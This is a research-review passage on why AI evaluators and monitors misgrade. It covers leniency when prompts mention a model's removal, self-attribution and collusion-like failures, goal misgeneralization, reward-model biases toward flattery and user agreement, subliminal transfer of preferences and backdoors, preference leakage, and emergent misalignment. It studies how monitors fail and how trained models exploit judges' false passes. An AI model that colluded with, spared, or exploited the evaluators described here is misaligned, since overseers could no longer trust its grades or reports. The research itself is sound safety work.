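The largest drop in unsafe verdicts on the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, came from DeepSeek-R1 on HarmBench's subtly harmful responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the sentence about deployment, or about 15 fewer out of 150. One passage in the paper attributes this drop to the threat of removal, but the results tables show that it came with the deployment sentence. This was the most extreme of many comparisons, and the average drop over both benchmarks and all four kinds of response was much smaller. It was between 0.3 and 2.6 points for each evaluator and sentence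 in the full results, although the paper's summary table gives 2.2 to 3.5.

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on these benchmarks went in the lenient direction. That count includes comparisons in which nothing changed, and the published tables give a slightly different total:

| Benchmark | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
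| Total | 46 | 10 | 16 |

Leniency is still the main pattern, but most of it comes from HarmBench. The 72 comparisons also aren't independent, because each baseline is used in three of them. If a baseline was high by chance, all three would look lenient.

The count also excludes MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which evaluators usually became more lenient toward flawed answers but stricter toward refusals. DeepSeek-V3 rated 55.0% of the refusals unsafe at baseline and 66.3% after the threat of removal. A refusal provides nothing harmful, so the additional unsafe ratings were false fails.

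The researchers expected the deployment sentence to make evaluators stricter. An evaluator that weighed the consequences and cared about users would be more reluctant to pass a harmful response from a model about to reach millions of people. An evaluator that wanted to spare the other model would be most lenient when low scores meant permanent removal, and would have much less reason for leniency when they only meant a smaller release. The results matched neither prediction. The average fall, calculated from the full results, was 2.2 points for retraining, 1.3 for removal and 1.2 for deployment. A habit of softening the verdict whenever the prompt mentions something important would explain why all three sentences made evaluators somewhat more lenient on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught the models to avoid conflict.

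The pattern could still come from calculation, because an evaluator that wanted other models to spread as widely as possible would also be lenient in all three cases. But there is no other evidence that the evaluator has such an ambitious goal. The study also didn't include a prompt with an equally long and solemn sentence that mentioned no consequences, so any official-sounding preamble might have the same effect.

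DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and Gupta and colleagues searched that text for signs that it had considered the consequences. They report none in 4,560 verdicts and conclude that reading an evaluator's reasoning wouldn't reveal the bias. But they searched only for keywords, so they could have missed a remark such as "a lot depends on this for the other model". The list also included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". These should turn up occasionally in thousands of passages about harmful requests, even if the evaluator ignored the consequences, so a count of zero is a reason to doubt that the search worked as intended.

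### What the shifts reveal about intent

Khullar and colleagues think scheming is very unlikely to be the cause when these models pass their own unsafe code, and the weak effect of stated authorship supports them. An evaluator colluding with itself would have a reason to be lenient whenever it learned that the patch was its own, including from the prompt. It might suspect that the prompt was false, but that would take still more strategic capability.

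They conclude that ruling out intentional scheming isn't enough to rule out collusion-like failures, and that finding such failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming. The first conclusion matters for inability arguments, because a developer could show convincingly that a small model can't scheme, use it to review its own patches in the same conversation, and still get many more false passes than if it reviewed them in a new conversation. The second matters when a monitor has approved its own harmful action. Investigators should first repeat the rating in a new conversation. A low rating there would make self-attribution bias a plausible explanation but wouldn't prove it, because an evaluator that colluded only when it recognised its own action could behave the same way.

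In a discussion of *Value Leakage*, a related study, a commenter pointed out that when a model's written reasoning denies an influence on its answer, the denial is as consistent with the model having no access to the cause as with concealment. The same is true when the reasoning doesn't mention the influence.

The experiment on consequences comes closest to testing for deliberate misgrading. A sharper version would vary a single word, so that half the prompts say models with low scores will be removed and the other half say models with high scores will be. An evaluator trying to protect the other model should become lenient in the first case and strict in the second, while one that reacts out of habit to talk of removal should shift its verdicts in the same direction in both.

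## Evaluators that learned the wrong criterion

An evaluator can misgrade a stranger's work even in a new conversation with nothing at stake, because training taught it a different rule from the one its principals intended. Researchers first demonstrated this fault in video games, where it is easier to see than in a grader.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained AI agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorise a sequence of moves, but in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

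After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level. The agent generally ignored it and ran past the enemies and obstacles to the right-hand end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't teach the agent which rule was intended. The agent learned to go right, which seems to have been the easier rule. Measuring how often the agent gets the coin can hide this, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The researchers thought the difference might only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

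Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent meets conditions unlike its training and still acts capably, but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) broadens the definition to any system that learns. In the new conditions, the system must still have the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal.

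Goal Misgeneralization (Shah et al., 2022) includes an example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was shown ten dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. With one or three unknowns, it still asked for the right values. The prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted a slightly different goal, to ask at least one question before answering.

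### Lack of skill and badly chosen rewards

Two other faults can be mistaken for this one. The table illustrates all three with CoinRun and with an evaluator that should pass only true answers.

| Fault | In CoinRun | In an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The agent gets stuck or falls into lava | It can't tell whether an answer is true |
| Wrongly specified reward | The designers pay the agent for reaching the wall | It learns from people who approved any answer with citations |
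| Goal misgeneralization | The designers pay for the coin, but the coin is always by the wall | It learns from accurate labels, but true answers nearly always had citations |

More skill helps an evaluator that lacks ability but may worsen the grading of one that learned the wrong criterion. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan, since a better planner with the wrong goal reaches that goal more often. A system trained on a wrongly specified reward scores well on that reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on its own training reward once the coin moved.

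It can be hard to tell which fault occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store despite training meant to make it harmless. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its human labellers to put helpfulness first, so the labels may have rewarded this kind of answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur at once.

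### An evaluator that rewards citations

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which acts as an evaluator by estimating how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Although the critic had received correct rewards throughout training, it had learned to value being near the end of the level rather than the coin.

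A grader might use citations as a proxy for correctness. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, and 90% of the correct answers cite sources, compared with 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Cites sources | Cites nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 50 |
| Wrong | 50 | 450 |

Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and that 450 of the correct answers and 50 of the incorrect ones cite sources. If the evaluator passes every answer with citations and fails the rest, it grades 900 correctly, so it is 90% accurate. If every answer cites sources, perhaps because a new chatbot always adds citations, and half the answers are still correct, the evaluator passes all 1,000. Its accuracy falls to 50%, and its false passes rise from 50 to 500.

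This requires no planning or awareness, because the evaluator is only reacting to one feature of the text, as it did when that feature was useful. Proving that it can't scheme would therefore not correct any of the 500 false passes.

Developers usually check an evaluator by measuring its accuracy on labelled examples held out from training, but this also misses the fault. If those examples come from the same mixture, the citation rule scores 90%, the same as an evaluator that checks the facts and makes random mistakes 10% of the time. On the 100 answers where citations and correctness don't match, the fact-checker gets about 90 right and the citation rule gets none. A developer could find this in the held-out data, but only by thinking to split the results by citations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that high accuracy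 on held-out preferences can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts.

Reading an evaluator's reasons may help reveal that it learned the wrong criterion. *R-Align* (2026) describes evaluators that pick the better answer but justify the choice badly, for example by praising the answer's bullet points when the criterion was empathy. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this error because the verdict is correct.

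The citation example is harsher than real training in one respect, because an evaluator could learn from the 100 exceptions to the rule in the data. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. But exceptions don't always help so quickly. The same researchers trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, then varied its position within a region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Checking a factual claim is also much harder than seeing a coin, so a grader may gain more from a shortcut than a game-playing agent does.

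### What reward models learn from preference data

The best place to look for this fault is in reward models, which are evaluators that developers train specifically to score answers. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one a person preferred. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, training usually treats the probability that a person prefers A as

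P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Nothing in this procedure tells the model why people preferred an answer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the dataset used to train four reward models. When only one answer used technical jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

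Even the small lean toward jargon can have a large effect. If a reward model learned nothing else from the data, the formula would fit best with a jargon bonus of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18 points. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with the bonus would always score higher, so a lean of 54 to 46 in the data would become 100 to 0 in the verdicts.

To test what the models had learned, the researchers rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They gave 100 pairs per feature to the four reward models, three general models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and people, with three human judgements per pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half for both vagueness and jargon. The general models preferred the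 flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Lists are a less clear case. The reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the training data, but they may not have exaggerated the preference, because people shown the same rewritten pairs chose the lists about as often. The models were right if the principals want answers that readers like. If the principals want accurate answers, the reward was wrongly specified, because the people who supplied the labels were rewarding something else. The preference for vague answers is a better example of goal misgeneralization, because the people who judged the pairs didn't share it.

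The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the added feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by about 4 points for flattery. This is equivalent to moving the coin in some of the training levels, and it too requires developers to know which feature to vary.

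### Length, doubt and agreement

Newer reward models have some of the same faults and some new ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models.

One test of length bias used school maths problems with three answers each: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words), and a correct one padded to about 480 words. An older model could not tell right from wrong when the answers were of similar length, but it often preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, so on those pairs alone it would have looked like a competent maths grader. Several newer models instead preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust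 Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found a strong bias against long maths answers among the reward models it used for comparison.

Correcting an evaluator's preference for one feature may also strengthen its preference for another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names agreement with the user and confident wording as the features most likely to replace length when developers suppress it. Its list also includes redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds exclamation marks and bold text.

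All five models that Fein and colleagues tested were biased by how confident an answer sounded. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt, whereas a principal who cares about truth would want the reverse.

Their test of agreement is the closest to CoinRun because it first established that the reward model had the skill, by keeping only the questions on which the model gave its highest score to the correct answer. They then added the user's suggested answer to each question and recorded how often the reward model favoured that answer.

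| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63% | 60% |

Every model could find the right answer but often abandoned it when a user suggested a different one. The right-hand column shows that DeBERTa dropped a correct answer 40% of the time even when the user supported it, and the smallest Skywork model did so 16% of the time. Some of these two models' changes in the other column are therefore probably due to instability, not deference to the user. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of deference, because it almost never dropped a correct answer that the user supported.

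These tests mostly used questions with known answers, so they don't show how large the biases are on open-ended work such as essays, where there is no answer key and a shortcut would be hardest to notice.

### Unfamiliar material

Goal misgeneralization predicts that a grader will do well on familiar material and badly when the proxy it learned stops tracking quality. *SteerRM* (2026) reports such a result, with many reward models scoring close to chance on the RM-Bench benchmark's hard cases, which control for style.

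*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that express different users' preferences. The best model picked the right answer from a set only 49.27% of the time. The models may have learned a fixed preference from their training data, or they may have lacked the skill to understand what the prompts asked for.

A small rewording that keeps the meaning can also reverse a reward model's correct verdict. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found such rewordings by searching for them, so its results show that these weak points exist but not how often ordinary text hits them. A model in training can find weak points too, since earlier work cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that models trained against judges learn to exploit the judges' false passes.

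### Biases located inside the judge

A wrong verdict alone doesn't show whether the evaluator failed to recognize the better answer or recognized it and graded on something else. To distinguish these cases, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examined the internals of 64 evaluators whose parameters are public. It concentrated on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes deliberately misleading pairs in which the worse answer looks better.

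On LLMBar's easy pairs, the median judge among 50 agreed with the human label 89% of the time. On the misleading pairs, the average was 45.6%, even after the researchers ran each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. A judge that only lacked skill would score about 50%, so a lower score means something biased the judge toward the wrong answer. Length is a likely cause, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on these pairs.

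The researchers then trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The probe learned from human labels to predict the better answer, and it was right 84.6% of the time. Part of that accuracy came from length and other surface features, but with the influence of nine such features removed, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the judges' verdicts had not reflected.

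The researchers also changed the activations while the judges were running, to test what caused the biases. Position bias came partly from a few attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. Switching off the most important ones reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. For length, the researchers found a single pattern in the activations that tracked it, and removing that pattern eliminated the preference for longer answers. Much of the bias therefore comes from ordinary parts of the network that researchers can find and switch off.

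However, removing the length pattern didn't make the judges agree with people more often. Fein and colleagues used a similar technique on their reward models and reduced the biases for length, hedging and position with almost no loss of general accuracy. The technique didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because the models seem to represent helpful and harmful agreement in the same way.

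Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that the judge used the information their probe found in its activations, since information can be present there without being used. They trained the probe on labels from the same benchmark they tested it on, and it failed when they moved it to another benchmark without new labels. On two benchmarks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, reading the activations gave no advantage. All the evaluators had public parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

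### Whether a grader has goals or only makes errors

A sceptic could accept all this evidence and still object to the term "goal misgeneralization". The CoinRun agent jumps, dodges and steers toward the end of the level, while a grader reads a text and returns a number. On this view, the grader makes errors but has no goals, so the term makes a statistical fault sound intentional.

The two definitions differ on this. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs only if a system's behaviour is better explained as an agent pursuing some reward than as a device following a fixed mechanism. They tested this in a small grid world by calculating how probable the observed moves were under each explanation. The probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a system that reliably went to the wrong square and 0.07 for one that got stuck. A single verdict provides very little evidence for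 choosing between the explanations, because an evaluator that wants citations and one that returns a pass when it detects them would give the same grade.

Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour fits another goal and that the system could do the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. The system need not have an internal goal or "desire". The judges in *Opening LLM Judges* come close to meeting the second condition, since a small probe and some labels recovered better verdicts from them. But the probe reads the judge without changing it, so this is suggestive, not conclusive.

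The sceptic's objection makes little practical difference for a grader that only returns scores. The citation evaluator passes 500 wrong answers whether it has a goal or a quirk. The distinction matters when someone has to predict how the grader will behave in untested conditions, and there are ways to check which description fits.

One way to test whether an evaluator has learned a wrong criterion is to write down the suspected criterion and use it to predict verdicts on very different material, such as computer code or legal advice. If "passes whatever cites sources" predicts the mistakes everywhere, the evaluator has a stable wrong criterion. If each kind of material needs its own explanation, the mistakes are better described as separate errors. Findings on reward models suggest a collection of quirks rather than a single criterion, since the same model may penalise length on maths problems,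 reward confident wording and defer to users.

A grader can apply a criterion consistently without having it as a goal. To test for a goal, researchers would have to let the grader do something besides grade, such as ask for revisions, choose which answers to review or rewrite the rubric. A grader merely biased toward citations would go on giving them extra points, while one that pursued citations would ask for more of them and find another way to get them if its requests went unanswered. Langosco and colleagues ran an equivalent test in CoinRun by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times, which showed that it was heading right and not toward the wall. The grader studies described here measured only verdicts, so they don't show whether the graders had goals.

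Which criterion an evaluator learned matters more when the evaluator can do more. An AI code reviewer that can edit files and send work back could reshape the code to fit a mistaken criterion, even if it had no ill will toward the people it works for.

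## Dispositions inherited from training data

If an evaluator rewards citations because good answers in its training data usually had them, its developer can find the cause by studying the labels. Other tendencies are harder to trace because they come from data that seems unrelated to them. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is often larger, and the developer gets a cheaper model with much of the teacher's skill. Distillation is an obvious way to build a small evaluator, but the student may also pick up the teacher's other tendencies, even if it is too weak to scheme.

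### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and other researchers can't repeat them exactly because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service they relied on. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the procedure with three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B:

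1. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.
2. They had the teacher continue sequences of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. They threw out any continuation that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the system prompt.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal.

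The control was a second student trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the special prompt. If the two students differ consistently, the teacher's prompt must be the cause.

The experiments also covered politicians and actors, and the effect was larger for politicians than for animals. In one case, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that supposedly loved elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control did. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. When the teachers continued chess openings instead of number sequences, the effect was generally weaker but still present.

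Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the preference. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a biased teacher's sequences from the control's had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

### Why a shared starting model helps

Cloud and others found no transfer between models that had started from different random parameters, and proved a mathematical result that helps explain why. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's, provided that both began with the same parameters.

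In a hypothetical example, a teacher model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0. Its answer to a certain number question is 2u + v, and its fondness for owls is u + v. A developer trains the teacher until its fondness for owls is 2. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on that fondness, so u and v both rise to 1. This also changes the teacher's answer to the number question from 0 to 3.

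The developer then trains a fresh copy of the original model to answer 3 to the number question. Because u has twice the influence of v on this answer, u rises to 1.2 and v to 0.6. The student's fondness for owls is now 1.8, although its training never involved owls. If the student had been a different model, whose fondness for owls was u − 2v, the same training would have left its fondness at 0.

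Real models have billions of parameters and messier training, so the preference can fail to transfer or even reverse. The proof also concerns a teacher whose parameters have changed, while the teachers in the number experiment above had only a different system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that case. They found that the system prompt acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the prompt in place, the students acquired almost none of the preference. The vector did not make the model more or less likely to name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs as its favourite, and preferences for these animals did not transfer.

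The signal seems to be in a small part of the data. Schrodi and others traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare positions in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would predict different numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team left those positions out of training.

### The dispute over how general the effect is

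Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a setting called its rank. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the model's parameters instead.

The inherited preference also depended on the system prompt. A student trained at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, 12.9% with no system prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt saying that the model was ChatGPT. The untrained model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. This matters for evaluators because their grading instructions usually differ from the prompts in their training data.

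The claim about LoRA has not held up well. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026), a preliminary forum post, reports that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When Feng chose a suitable learning rate for each rank and used many more examples, Qwen2.5-7B acquired the preference at every rank. The model also acquired it when Feng trained all its parameters, although this took up to a million examples. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA, in a much smaller model.

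Feng's post also shows that sampling a student's answers can miss a gradual change. In one run, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand training steps, even though the probability it gave to the word "cat" was rising smoothly throughout.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting parameters. For each kind of pairing, they trained many students on teachers' number sequences and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The first three rows below are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

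| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

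All of these percentages are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared start. But a shared start makes it much stronger, and some of the largest gains between different models came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

Many developers distil in another way, by training the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer with this method in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In a separate comparison of Pythia models of the same size, they found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting model. Part of this transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed the names from a version of the training, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to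 the 410-million-parameter one.

Several teams have found subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, though its strength varies greatly with the preference and the training setup. Ministral 8B seems to show almost no effect. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports transfer in a Llama model. More consequential traits may also transfer this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports it for learned capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger).

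The experiments on animals, trees and politicians show that a student model can acquire a teacher model's stated favourites. None of them measured grades, so it is an inference that a preference for certain kinds of answer would transfer in the same way.

### Preference leakage

The effect of shared training data on grades is easier to study when the evaluator produced the data that the graded model was trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours student models trained on its outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teacher models then compared the students' answers to two sets of general questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

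Li and colleagues measured the bias by comparing how two judges rated the same students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If there are no ties, the calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, so the pair's preference leakage score is 20%. Each judge rates its own student as the winner, so at least one of them must be wrong.

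Averaged over the two question sets, the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini they were 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero, which could mean either that neither judge favoured its student or that the two judges had the same taste. The score can therefore miss a bias that the judges share, such as both overrating the same student.

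The effect also appeared when the judge wasn't the student's direct teacher. These scores are for the GPT and Gemini judges with Mistral students.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
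| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's answers trained one Mistral model, whose answers trained another. The judge still favoured the second model almost as much as one trained directly on its answers. Both Mistral models started from the same base model, which may have made it easier for the judge's habits to carry over.

The judges were not recognising their students, since they did about as well as guessing or worse when Li and colleagues asked them to. A small text classifier, however, could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers carried a detectable mark of their teacher. Much of that mark was superficial. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had a similar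 effect.

These experiments show that judges disagree in a way that favours their own students, but they don't measure how accurate either judge is. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing its student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Rewording the instructions didn't help, but adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

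### Values from pretraining

Reward models usually start as general language models, so two reward models trained on the same human preferences can still differ because their base models were pretrained on different text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) looked for such differences in ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It recorded the reward each model gave to every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

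The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma-based ones gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Llama-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love".

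The difference was already there before anyone trained the models to grade. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to each word. If Gemma gives a word the probability p and Llama gives it q, their measure is

½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The second factor is positive when Llama favours the word more than Gemma does, and the first keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the result. For example, a word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 would score 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. Among more than 85,000 words and word pieces, "Freedom" scored highest for the "greatest thing" question, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons of different-sized Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

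To test whether training could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training on 77,000 human preferences, but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to mostly close it. Another team's models, trained by a method that preserves more of the original language model, still had a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences.

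This experiment measured an evaluator's scores directly, though on an unusual task. The question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so neither model misgraded the responses. The result is still a problem for a developer who assumes that a reward model's values come entirely from the people who supplied the preferences, because some of them came from the base model. Most of the test answers were single words, so the size of the effect on ordinary essays or advice is uncertain.

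### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

Training data can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and others fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the same insecure code came with the explanation that it was for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

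One explanation is that bad code without an innocent reason is evidence about what sort of author would write it, and the model becomes more like that sort of author on every subject. To test this idea, the same study found a pattern in Qwen2.5-14B's activations that seemed to represent such a persona. When the researchers removed the pattern throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model without the bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. This is good evidence about one model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the general cause as still contested.

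Other researchers have found the effect in models of many families and sizes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varies by question.

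Measured rates of misaligned answers depend on AI evaluators, since researchers usually have a model score the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work showing that the rate for the same answers shifts substantially with a different judge or pass mark. Some answers may also look misaligned only because fine-tuning damaged the general ability of the model that wrote them.

These studies measured models' answers and honesty, not their grading, but the same shift could plausibly affect grading. A developer might fine-tune a code reviewer on old approvals, many of which let security holes through. The reviewer could learn to pass code with similar holes, which would be an ordinary proxy or labelling fault. If emergent misalignment carried over to grading, the reviewer might also become too lenient toward dangerous medical advice. This wouldn't require strategic capability, since the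 misaligned models in these studies gave their bad answers openly.

### A small evaluator distilled from the models it grades

Suppose a company wants a reviewer that is too weak to scheme. It trains a small model on 100,000 verdicts by its large coding model, then uses the small model to review code from the large model's successors. The table shows how directly the evidence applies to this reviewer.

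| Disposition | What researchers measured | Were these grades? | What remains untested for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference leakage | Judges' win rates for students trained on their answers | Yes | Whether a student favours its teacher's answers |
| Values from pretraining | Reward scores, mostly for single words | Yes | The effect on code or long answers |
| Subliminal learning | Students' stated favourites | No | Whether a taste in answers transfers |
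| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers and honesty | No | Whether verdicts change too |

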